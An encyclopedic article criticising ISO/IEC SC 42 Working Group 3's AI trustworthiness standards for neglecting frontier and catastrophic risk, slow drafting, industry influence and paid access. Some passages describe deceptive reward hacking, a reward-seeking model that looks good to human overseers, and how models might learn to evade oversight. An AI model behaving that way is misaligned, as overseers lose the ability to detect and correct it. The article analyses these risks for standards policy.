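# Criticisms of the ISO/IEC trustworthiness standards (SC 42 Working Group 3) as applied to advanced AI

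## What Working Group 3 does and how its standards are made

Working Group 3 (WG 3) is a group of experts who draft international standards on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its documents cover managing the risks of AI systems, finding bias, testing robustness, explaining outputs and keeping people in control. The standards are voluntary, though contracts and laws can require compliance. Critics say the standards lag behind the technology, neglect its most serious risks, are too influenced by industry and cost money to read.

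Much of this criticism concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The critics worry mainly about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or humanity losing control of AI systems. One possible cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

### ISO, IEC and the AI subcommittee

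The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organisations, called national bodies. They include the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States, DIN for Germany and the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI). ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, since 1987. JTC 1's committees have produced 3,666 standards and bring together some 4,500 experts, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

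SC 42 is the JTC 1 subcommittee for AI and first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). It writes AI standards for general use and advises other ISO and IEC committees working on AI in their own fields. ANSI runs its secretariat, and ISO lists Wael William Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 40 published documents, 61 active projects and more than 800 experts. In that year, 49 national bodies took part as full members and 26 as observers.

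Five working groups do most of SC 42's drafting. WG 1 covers foundational standards, WG 2 data, WG 3 trustworthiness, WG 4 use cases and applications, and WG 5 computational approaches. SC 42 also has joint working groups with other committees on subjects such as software testing, health care and functional safety.

Ireland provides both the convenor of WG 3, David Filip, and its secretary, Aditya Mohan. SC 42 approved Filip's current appointment at a meeting in Versailles (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). A convenor leads the group's discussions and reports to SC 42, and must set aside any national position in that role. The group meets mostly remotely, and held 41 teleconferences between the SC 42 meetings of April and October 2024 (Filip, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, 2024). Much of SC 42's debate on ethical and societal concerns takes place in WG 3, according to NSAI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC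 42 Structure*.

Few critics name WG 3. Most address SC 42 or ISO/IEC standards as a whole, and some mean the separate European committee. The difference matters because these bodies could fix different problems. WG 3 drafts the text of a risk management standard, but the national bodies in SC 42 decide whether to start the project, and ISO and IEC set the procedure and own the copyright.

### From idea to published standard

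The procedure comes from the Directives, a rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) revised this year. The new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, so most of WG 3's existing documents were developed under older rules. The sequence of stages has changed little, and ISO/IEC 42105, WG 3's guidance on human oversight, illustrates it.

An idea can begin as a preliminary work item (PWI), a topic that a committee explores before deciding whether to propose a standard. This optional stage suits emerging technologies that are too immature for a target date. Under the new rules, a PWI lapses if it has not led to a proposal within 24 months. The oversight guidance developed from PWI 18966, which WG 3 then kept open to explore a possible second document, on governance.

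The next step is a new work item proposal. A national body, another committee or an outside organisation with the closest form of liaison status can make one. SC 42's liaison partners of that kind include the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI. The participating members of SC 42 then vote, normally over 12 weeks. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of its supporters must also nominate experts to do the work. Abstentions and "no" votes without a stated reason do not count. A 2024 ballot on whether to launch a proposal on risk management for generative AI drew 23 votes in favour, 6 against and 11 abstentions. Filip reported this as 79.3% support, since only 29 of the 40 responses counted. The oversight project won approval in August 2023.

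A project leader and the nominated experts now write a working draft. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. WG 3 works by consensus during this stage, which lasts until the group agrees on a text.

The text then goes to the whole of SC 42 as a committee draft. National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts may follow until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus. In ISO/IEC usage, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the rules expressly deny the objector a veto. An objector who is still unhappy can appeal. If the chair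 doubts there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

At the enquiry stage, every national body may vote, including those that take no part in SC 42. The vote on the draft International Standard lasts 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are positive and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The second condition can be harder to meet. If only participating members vote and they split 28 to 12, the 70% in favour meets the first condition, but the draft fails because 30% are against. The vote on the oversight guidance opened on 24 November 2025, according to ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute. The public enquiry in Germany closed 12 weeks later, on 16 February 2026, according to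 DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

A draft that passes without needing technical changes can go straight to publication. If it needs changes, the committee can issue a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two conditions. After that, nobody may alter the technical content. Publication should follow within six weeks of approval.

Within five years of publishing a first edition, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can extend its life by up to 12 years, with no overall limit. The committee may start a revision at any time. From May 2027, committees will manage this process through "stability dates" that they set themselves, instead of the present systematic review.

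### Votes and deadlines

Each country has one vote in SC 42, whatever its population or the size of its AI industry. Two organisations from the same country that want to take part must form a single delegation. Participating members must vote, and ISO or IEC can demote those that persistently fail to. Observers can comment and attend meetings, and the chair has no vote.

Companies have no vote either, although their employees can serve as experts and try to shape their national body's position. That body must take account of all relevant interests in its country, usually through a national committee that mirrors SC 42. Ireland's committee had 46 members in 2025. The rule of one vote per country therefore applies to the ballots, but not to the drafting of the text or the membership of the national committees.

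Until this October, a project had 18, 24 or 36 months to get from approval to publication, depending on its track. WG 3's revision of its quality model for AI systems, for instance, was approved on 5 March 2024 on the 24-month track, so its limit date was 5 March 2026 until the group asked for the longer track. The separate tracks no longer exist, a change Rossi (2026) announced to ISO's members in May in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Every project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year for an International Standard. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that misses the limit.

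### What the group has written

WG 3 produces three main types of document, and they differ in what they can ask of a reader.

An International Standard passes through the full procedure above. It may set requirements or only give guidance, as the group's risk management standard does. A technical specification (TS) is for a subject still under development, or for a text that failed to get full agreement as an International Standard. It may also contain requirements, and two specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem. The drafters can skip the committee stage and go to a single eight-week ballot, in which two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the text. A technical report (TR) contains only information, with no requirements, recommendations or permissions, and can be published with a simple majority.

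| Document | Subject | Type | Year | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness in AI | Technical report | 2020 | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions | Technical report | 2021 | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Ethical and societal concerns | Technical report | 2022 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | International Standard | 2023 | Published |
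| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification | 2024 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance for human oversight | International Standard | Not yet published | Draft; enquiry closed February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical specification | Not yet published | Approved project, September 2025 |

The first five had all been published by October 2024, and the standards retailer iTeh lists the three reports and the risk management standard for sale. The project page in DIN's *Information technology* still listed the oversight guidance as a draft in May 2026. The entry for TS 25568 is based on SC 42's September 2025 business plan.

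The listed documents contain few requirements. Three of the seven are reports, which cannot contain any, and both International Standards are guidance. WG 3 does write requirements elsewhere, for example in a draft on AI-enhanced nudging (using AI to steer people's choices). Still, in 2024 Filip said that one of the group's key issues was the need for verifiable requirements that regulators could use.

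People often credit WG 3 with several well-known documents that come from other groups. The most important is ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, which sets out how an organisation should govern its AI work. SC 42 gave it to WG 1, as the meeting record from ISO/IEC JTC 1 shows. Irish experts are prominent in WG 1 too, as NSAI provides its convenor and the project editor of 42001, which may add to the confusion. A planned specification for testing generative AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, belongs to a joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the joint group as responsible internationally and DIN's "Trustworthiness" committee as responsible within Germany.

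### How a voluntary standard gains force

Certification is the most direct route. Independent auditors, not ISO or IEC, check an organisation against a standard and issue a certificate. For AI, the main standard used this way is ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025 SC 42 published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors. An organisation can use WG 3's risk management guidance to build the management system that the auditors examine, but the certificate is for conformity with 42001. WG 3 takes no position on who should do the checking. In 2024 it removed a reference to self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope of its nudging project, on the grounds that ISO/IEC standards should remain neutral on that point.

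A government department or a large company can make the same standards a condition of doing business by asking its suppliers for a certificate or by writing a standard into a contract. The contract then binds the supplier, even though no law requires the standard.

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that write technical regulations should base them on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. ISO and IEC design their procedures to meet the agreement's principles. An ISO/IEC standard can therefore shape regulation in countries whose experts had little part in writing it.

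ISO/IEC standards can have their strongest legal effect in Europe. National bodies anywhere may adopt an ISO/IEC document as a national standard. At the European level, CEN and CENELEC, the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC, decide whether to adopt it. Their joint AI committee is JTC 21. The European Commission has asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Adoption by CEN and CENELEC alone does not have this effect.

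JTC 21 takes over international texts, develops texts jointly with SC 42 and writes its own. The European version of 42001 entered the enquiry stage in November 2025, according to iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. The nudging project began in JTC 21 and became a joint project under ISO's lead. On human oversight, JTC 21 has a separate text alongside WG 3's guidance. The draft in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026.

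## What the standards say about catastrophic and misalignment risks

WG 3's main document on risk is ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023. It describes a process that an organisation can use to find its own risks and decide what to do about them. It does not list catastrophic risks or set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. How well the process handles a catastrophic risk depends partly on what "risk" means.

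### The process in ISO/IEC 23894

The standard adapts ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management for organisations of every kind. It follows that guide clause by clause and adds advice where the drafters thought AI needed it. It applies to any organisation that develops, produces, deploys or uses AI. Peter Deussen of Microsoft, who edited the standard, says in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022) that it concerns risks to the organisation, and that it addresses effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks.

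An organisation first decides which activities to examine and studies their legal and social setting. It then sets risk criteria for judging how serious a risk is, choosing the values itself. The criteria include how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to turn them into a level of risk, how to account for combinations of risks, and how much risk the organisation can bear.

The organisation next identifies its risks. It lists what could be lost and what that is worth to the organisation, to individuals and to society. It then looks for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, existing controls and possible consequences. Two annexes offer prompts, listed in the contents of Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), an identical national edition. Annex A has 11 objectives, including safety, security, fairness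 and robustness. Annex B has seven sources of risk, including the level of automation, the complexity of the environment and machine learning itself. Neither annex has a heading for weapons, loss of control or misalignment, though an organisation could put a weapons risk under "security" and a misaligned model under "machine learning".

In the analysis step, the organisation estimates how severe and how likely the consequences would be. In the evaluation step, it compares those estimates with the criteria to see where it needs to act. It then has seven options for treating the risk: avoid the activity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, knowingly accept it, or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. A safety manual would not normally include the last option, but it follows from the definition of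 risk that the standard inherits.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm here means injury or damage, so a good outcome is never a risk. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the difference between these definitions often causes confusion.

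Under ISO/IEC 23894, a company whose new model could help a novice make a biological weapon would start from its objectives, which might be growth, a good reputation and compliance with the law. An attack would threaten all three through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The model's skill in biology could also attract customers, and the company would include this benefit in the same assessment. It would then compare its estimates with the criteria it chose and pick a treatment, such as withholding the model, filtering its answers, buying insurance or accepting the remaining risk.

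The company should consider what is valuable to individuals and society, so potential victims count in this process, but the company decides how much weight to give them. This problem is greatest for the largest harms. An attack that killed a million people would be far worse than one that killed 100,000, but the company's own losses could be much the same, because either attack might bankrupt it.

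Under Guide 51, the company starts from the people who could die. To use invented figures, suppose that, with safeguards in place, the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is one death a year, whatever happens to the company. Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing risk, with safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. For this model, that could mean removing dangerous material from the training data first, then adding filters, then warnings, though a warning would do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. The company would evaluate the risk before and after adding safeguards.

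The harm-based definition suits this case better, but it does not make the estimate easier. The company would still need to know how many people might attempt an attack and how much the model would help them. It would also have to decide how much expected harm is tolerable.

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) criticised international standards for tending to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas standards for the Act must address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Nannini, Smith and colleagues make the same criticism of ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard from WG 1, in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Adam Leon Smith edited WG 3's report on bias, and his co-author Enrico Panai became editor of its nudging project.

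However, ISO/IEC 42001 also has a clause on assessing the impact of AI systems, which NIST, the US standards agency, includes in its comparison of 42001 with its own risk framework. In May 2025 SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing impacts on individuals and societies. Organisations that follow these documents do have to consider outsiders, but they still set their own limits on how much harm is acceptable.

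### How the developers' own frameworks compare

Several leading AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required tests and safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work. Panai was again an author, as was Tom Lebrun of the Standards Council of Canada.

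| Step | ISO/IEC standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Factors to consider, such as likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds, mostly in words rather than numbers |
| Identification | A method for finding risks, with no set list | A set list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysis | Several techniques together, none of them compulsory | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with early signs that trigger deeper testing |
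| Evaluation | Comparison with the criteria; under Guide 51, both before and after safeguards | Often a direct link to a decision, such as Meta's "release", "do not release" or "stop development" |
| Treatment | General options | Specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release |

The comparison supports three criticisms of the standards. They have no thresholds designed for frontier AI. None of the three documents explicitly addresses incident reporting, although Microsoft and Anthropic provide for it in their frameworks. The standards also rarely include testing by outsiders, while OpenAI's framework includes third-party evaluations and stress tests. The company with the biology model could follow ISO/IEC 23894 closely and still have to devise the threshold, the test and the safeguard itself.

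The companies' frameworks also have serious gaps. Most do not define risk. OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft seems to mean the same thing. The companies seldom explain why they chose a threshold. Anthropic, among the most explicit, modelled its safety levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It is also unclear whether the same level in two fields, such as biological weapons and AI research, represents the same amount of risk.

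The companies also don't usually explain how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. For example, a test might show that a model helps novices with most steps of a laboratory procedure without indicating how many more attacks to expect. Aviation has a much clearer standard, which requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

The ISO approach is better suited to unfamiliar dangers in one respect. OpenAI's framework includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, so it could exclude a form of misalignment that nobody can yet measure. ISO 31000 has no such restriction. Organisations using it should also take account of the limits of their knowledge, which AI developers' frameworks tend not to mention.

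Ziosi and colleagues compared published documents and acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they publish. Their findings still suggest that neither kind of document is enough on its own.

### A planned specification on generative AI

In October 2024, Filip reported that "Safety (in general)" was still outstanding among the trustworthiness topics WG 3 was tracking. The group had already produced a report on functional safety, which concerns systems that must work correctly to prevent accidents, but the outstanding topic was broader.

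By then the group had also drawn up a proposal on the risks of generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. This idea won the 2024 preliminary ballot. SC 42 circulated the formal proposal on 29 October 2024 and gave its members until 22 January 2025 to vote. The proposed project leader was Qing An of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The proposal led to the draft technical specification ISO/IEC TS 25568.

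In its *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 acknowledges gaps in its own standards. According to the proposal, ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and too little detail on analysing consequences and likelihood. ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI risks, and existing ISO standards do not identify who is responsible for dealing with those risks. The JRC similarly found that year that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

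The proposal's list of risks begins with easier access to dangerous knowledge, including malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge. The other entries include false outputs, manipulation, privacy leaks and copyright infringement. No entry describes a model that pursues unintended aims, so judging by the form alone, SC 42 seems to have overlooked misalignment.

Under the heading "Human autonomy", however, the outline attached to the form for ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* lists accidental misalignment, badly specified goals and "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to act differently under human supervision to get higher rewards. The outline treats reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, as a new source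 of this risk. It assigns the problem to data providers and to the developers of foundation models and fine-tuned models.

Another objective in the outline is to avoid any "catastrophic threat" to people, society and the environment. But this objective covers only threats from "generated knowledge", such as CBRN information, and groups them with much less serious problems like obscene content. A system that escapes human control would come under "Human autonomy", with no indication that the result could be catastrophic.

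The larger weakness is that the clauses on risk analysis, treatment and controls, in the second half of the outline, are headings without text. A developer could learn from the outline that deceptive reward hacking exists, but not how to test for it, estimate its likelihood or respond to it. Blank clauses are normal in an outline, and the drafters may have filled them in since.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026) has taken longer than planned. The proposal set 20 August 2025 as the date for a draft and 20 January 2027 for publication. Work began on 12 February 2025, according to DIN. The committee draft stage opened only on 8 May 2026, the latest step listed in the document's catalogue entry. SC 42 must still resolve the comments and hold an eight-week ballot on the final text. To publish on time, the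 group would need to open that ballot by late November 2026.

### Would the standards lead a developer to misalignment?

One way to test these documents is to apply them to a hypothetical model that reinforcement learning has taught to aim for high scores from whatever grades its answers, instead of trying to help its users.

Ordinary testing could easily fail to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that tries to help, because the responses a grader rewards are usually the ones that help the user. The models' behavior differs when the grader rewards something that doesn't help the user, so the developer might have to create such a case deliberately.

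A developer following ISO/IEC 23894 should look for risk sources in machine learning, and a developer who already suspected reward-seeking could record it as one. But the process would not prompt the developer to test what the model does when the grader rewards something the user does not want. Ziosi and colleagues note that general risk standards leave specific techniques to other documents, such as ISO 31010, and that few researchers have explored how well those techniques work for frontier AI. The outline for TS 25568 comes much closer, since it describes a similar behaviour and names the developers responsible, but it also has no test for that behaviour.

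Two other WG 3 documents could weaken the criticism that the group has neglected misalignment. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how to observe a system's state and transfer control of it. The draft ISO/IEC 42105 builds on it with guidance on human control and monitoring. These measures could limit the damage from a misaligned model, whatever its aims, because an operator who can see a system going wrong can stop it without knowing the cause.

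They help less if the model's behaviour looks good to the person watching. A model that has learned to produce what graders approve of may do the same for a human overseer, who is in some ways another grader. Nannini and colleagues also point out that the draft of 42105 assumes a self-contained system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, an assumption that fails when one AI agent hands work to several others and they act in many small steps.

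The same paper usefully explains how a model might come to evade oversight. The model's training text contains many examples of people and AI systems doing so, and reinforcement learning may reward it for doing the same. The authors argue for controls outside the model because an instruction in the prompt cannot rule this out. But their argument concerns human oversight under the EU's AI Act and the standard that JTC 21 is writing for it, not WG 3's guidance. They are sceptical of more extreme scenarios, and place a system that changes its own goals without any outside control in "the domain of science fiction".

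Both 8200 and 42105 are mainly about controlling a system rather than finding out what it has learned to pursue, so neither is likely to lead a developer to discover the reward-seeking model.

### Can a general process cover any risk?

Defenders of the standards can reply that a general process covers any risk an organisation chooses to include. Deussen suggested in 2022 that risk management processes are comparable even when their scope and focus differ. A list of specific dangers would also go out of date quickly and would not concern most users. The biological weapon example partly supports the defenders' reply, because the company could take that risk through every step of ISO/IEC 23894.

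Anthropic obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026). Later recipients include Changi Airport in Singapore. The standard therefore has to suit both a frontier AI developer and an airport, and requiring the airport to test for biological weapons would make little sense.

The certificate is evidence that an auditor found Anthropic's management system, including its processes for assessing and treating AI risks, to conform to 42001. It doesn't show that the auditor tested a model, approved a danger threshold or looked for misalignment. The certification came six months before SC 42 published its requirements for auditors.

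Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons come from its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The case supports the claim that a general management system can exist alongside specific rules on catastrophic risk, but it is not evidence that the standard produced those rules. Another developer could leave biological weapons out of its risk assessment and apply for the same certificate. An auditor might well object to such an obvious omission, but the standard has no clause on biological weapons to cite.

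## Slow drafting, industry influence and paid access

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, June 2025) reports on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards. Some interviewees write standards at bodies such as ISO and IEC. Others work for rival groups, such as business consortia, or for governments and companies that use the standards. Roberts and Ziosi chose this mix because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation writing more of them. ISO funded their research, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate ISO's faults.

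The study is about bias in large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi say they did not design it to represent every area of AI. Its findings on procedure should still apply to catastrophic risk, because a standard on biological weapons would go through the same ballots as one on bias, and taking part would cost as much.

A standard on catastrophic risk would probably face less conflict over values than the study suggests, but more technical difficulty. Some interviewees doubted that an international committee could settle what counts as fair. One said that a standard built on the "four-fifths rule", a US test for discrimination in hiring, would be illegal to use in the UK. Countries are unlikely to disagree like this about whether mass casualties are bad, though they may disagree about how much risk to accept. But researchers already had well-tested ways to measure bias in simpler AI systems,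 and they have much less to build on for misalignment.

### Delays in Working Group 3

Interviewees thought ISO developed standards too slowly for problems at the cutting edge of AI. WG 3's projects have often taken longer than planned. The table combines dates from Filip's October 2024 report and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) with later news from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

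| WG 3 document | Due before the change | Due after the change | Position in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability (TS 6254) | 11 February 2024 | 10 November 2024 | Published in 2025 |
| Transparency taxonomy (12792) | 14 February 2025 | No change | Ready, but still unpublished in November |
| AI-enhanced nudging (25029) | 31 January 2026 | 20 April 2027 | Committee draft accepted with comments |
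| Quality models, second edition (25059) | 5 March 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Final approval stage |

Disagreement explains only part of the delay. The experts on the explainability document had reached a strong consensus, but then lost time making the agreed changes and editing the text. The transparency document lost about two months to administrative problems at the committee stage, and more before publication. WG 3 cancelled two meetings for a project on testing the robustness of neural networks because too few experts sent contributions, and SC 42 moved the project to the 36-month track. Not every member accepts the delays. The UK objected to the longer timetable for the quality models and abstained on the one for nudging.

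AI companies release models much faster than this. During the explainability document's nine-month extension, from February to November 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o and then a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

SC 42's basic vocabulary has also fallen behind. ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard that other SC 42 documents rely on, dates from 2022 and belongs to WG 1. National bodies voted on a generative AI amendment from 25 August to 17 November 2025, and iTeh lists 17 March 2027 as the publication date for the European version, more than four years after ChatGPT's release. The draft adds definitions of "large language model" and "foundation model", and describes AI alignment as bringing a system's "use and outcomes" into line with human values. This wording leaves out what the system has learned to pursue, so a model that behaves well only to get high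 scores from its grader could seem aligned as long as the outcomes were good. By November 2025 SC 42 was already planning another amendment, on AI agents.

According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole said that the four to five years spent on the risk standard ISO/IEC 23894 were far too long. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers that publishes its own guidance, so he is not neutral, but the dates support his criticism. SC 42 first met in April 2018, two months before OpenAI released its first GPT model, and published the standard in February 2023, a month before GPT-4.

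### Would faster drafting be better?

Defenders of the standards can reply that a document about process goes out of date slowly. The steps in ISO/IEC 23894 do not depend on the type of model, so a company can apply them to models that did not exist when WG 3 wrote the standard. Roberts and Ziosi also consider process and management standards more adaptable to new technology.

The reply is weaker for documents about particular techniques. SC 42 approved WG 3's specification on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released. It covers systems that sort things into categories or predict numbers. By the time the specification came out in 2024, much of the concern about bias had moved to systems that write text, and Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to them.

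Reaching consensus is slow because committees have to work through comments, but this gives objectors a chance to change the text. In the European committee, JTC 21, a single draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments, according to ETUC. Interviewees also said that the established bodies' procedures give them a strong reputation with governments and industry.

ISO and IEC have quicker routes, including one in which an outside organisation writes a specification and submits it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the result in their own interest. For example, if a group of AI developers submitted its own tests for dangerous capabilities, national bodies would be judging a text that the developers had already written.

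JTC 21 has faced the same choice. In October 2025 the board above it allowed drafts to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well, and asked for small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed texts. Some of the committee's experts objected, and its chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. A year later the European Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). That would still be about as long as ISO/IEC 23894 took.

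### Who takes part

Each country has one vote in SC 42, but a multinational company can have employees in many countries. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies place experts in several national committees. Each expert can argue for the company's position in their own committee, so the company may influence several votes, while a charity with one office can do this in only one country.

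A few countries can change the result of a ballot. The 2024 ballot on generative AI risks had 23 votes in favour and 6 against. Under the two-thirds rule for formal proposals, the proposal would have failed if four countries had switched from yes to no. But the study gives no example of a company changing a result this way, and national bodies must also weigh other interests.

SC 42's records also contain some evidence that the countries with the largest AI companies don't control its agenda. At the October 2024 meeting, the committee agreed to hold ballots on six proposed projects. The United States and the UK each objected to four, but all six went ahead. One was a WG 3 specification on the reliability of AI systems, which had become an approved project by November 2025. These votes were about which projects to start, though, and a company could have more influence over the wording.

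Interviewees said that civil society groups, small and medium-sized firms and poorer countries are under-represented because taking part requires so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is more than half of a 36-month project. Another contrasted well-paid industry specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

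Interviewees also said that poorer countries send smaller delegations and often abstain. Brazil abstained on all six proposed ballots in October 2024, although the record does not include its reasons. At the same meeting, SC 42 made 27 reappointments of project editors, who manage a document's text. Two went to editors from India, two to editors from China, and none to anyone from Africa or Latin America.

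Some frontier AI companies are also missing from SC 42. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent because it has no tradition of standards work and little reason to start. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, but an AI model works without them. These AI companies prefer faster-moving groups that publish similar guidance. Their absence complicates the criticism of industry influence, because established technology companies may have too much say in SC 42 while some of the people who know most about dangerous capabilities do not take part.

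China has been expanding its role. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 an official of China's market regulator said the country was leading 29 foundational international AI standards and coordinating work on 49 more for particular industries. The regulator organises leading companies and research institutes to do this work, so state and industry influence are hard to separate. China still has only one vote, but it has nearly 400 experts registered in ISO and IEC's AI work, according to DoNews' *我国牵头制定29项AI基础国际标准* (2026), a news item that an AI model generated. If that figure is right, it is about half of the roughly 800 experts SC 42 reported in 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same committees.

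A count of experts by employer would help test the claims about industry influence, but Roberts and Ziosi say there is very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards. SC 42's resolutions list editors by country, so Peter Deussen appears under Germany, with no mention of Microsoft.

The best-known dispute over how many experts come from industry concerns only the European committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a 2025 survey. But the survey relied on a questionnaire, "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and a headcount does not show who does most of the drafting.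 The Commission also said it holds no official figures and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to include companies, but not to keep their experts' employers secret. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

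Some interviewees said that efforts to widen participation had slowed the work further. Many newcomers could not attend regularly, some did not understand the procedure, and new arrivals reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. But WG 3's robustness project stalled because too few people contributed, so adding participants would not always slow the work. Funding the same people to attend for several years could improve both speed and balance. SC 42 has taken the smaller step of surveying its members on how to make joining easier, after a Canadian proposal in April 2025.

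### Paid standards and closed drafts

ISO and IEC hold the copyright in WG 3's documents and sell them through national bodies and retailers. Retailers often offer a free sample, but it can end before the important part. For example, iTeh's sample of the amendment on generative AI ends at the start of the clause that explains generative AI.

The cost adds up because the documents depend on each other. Someone checking how WG 3 deals with loss of control would need the guidance on human oversight, the controllability specification it extends and the terminology standard, as well as ISO/IEC 23894. A large company can easily afford these, but a student or a small charity would find it harder, and a member of the public who wants to check a company's claim to follow a standard would find it harder still.

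Outsiders cannot pay to see the drafting, because projects in progress are confidential and JTC 21's working papers require a personal login on a platform that CEN shares with ISO. A few SC 42 papers, including Filip's report, are available on the website of India's standards bureau. Without the drafts and comments, outsiders cannot tell who proposed a clause, or whether a committee considered a danger and then dropped it. They also cannot check whether the clauses in TS 25568 on analysing and treating generative AI risks are still empty.

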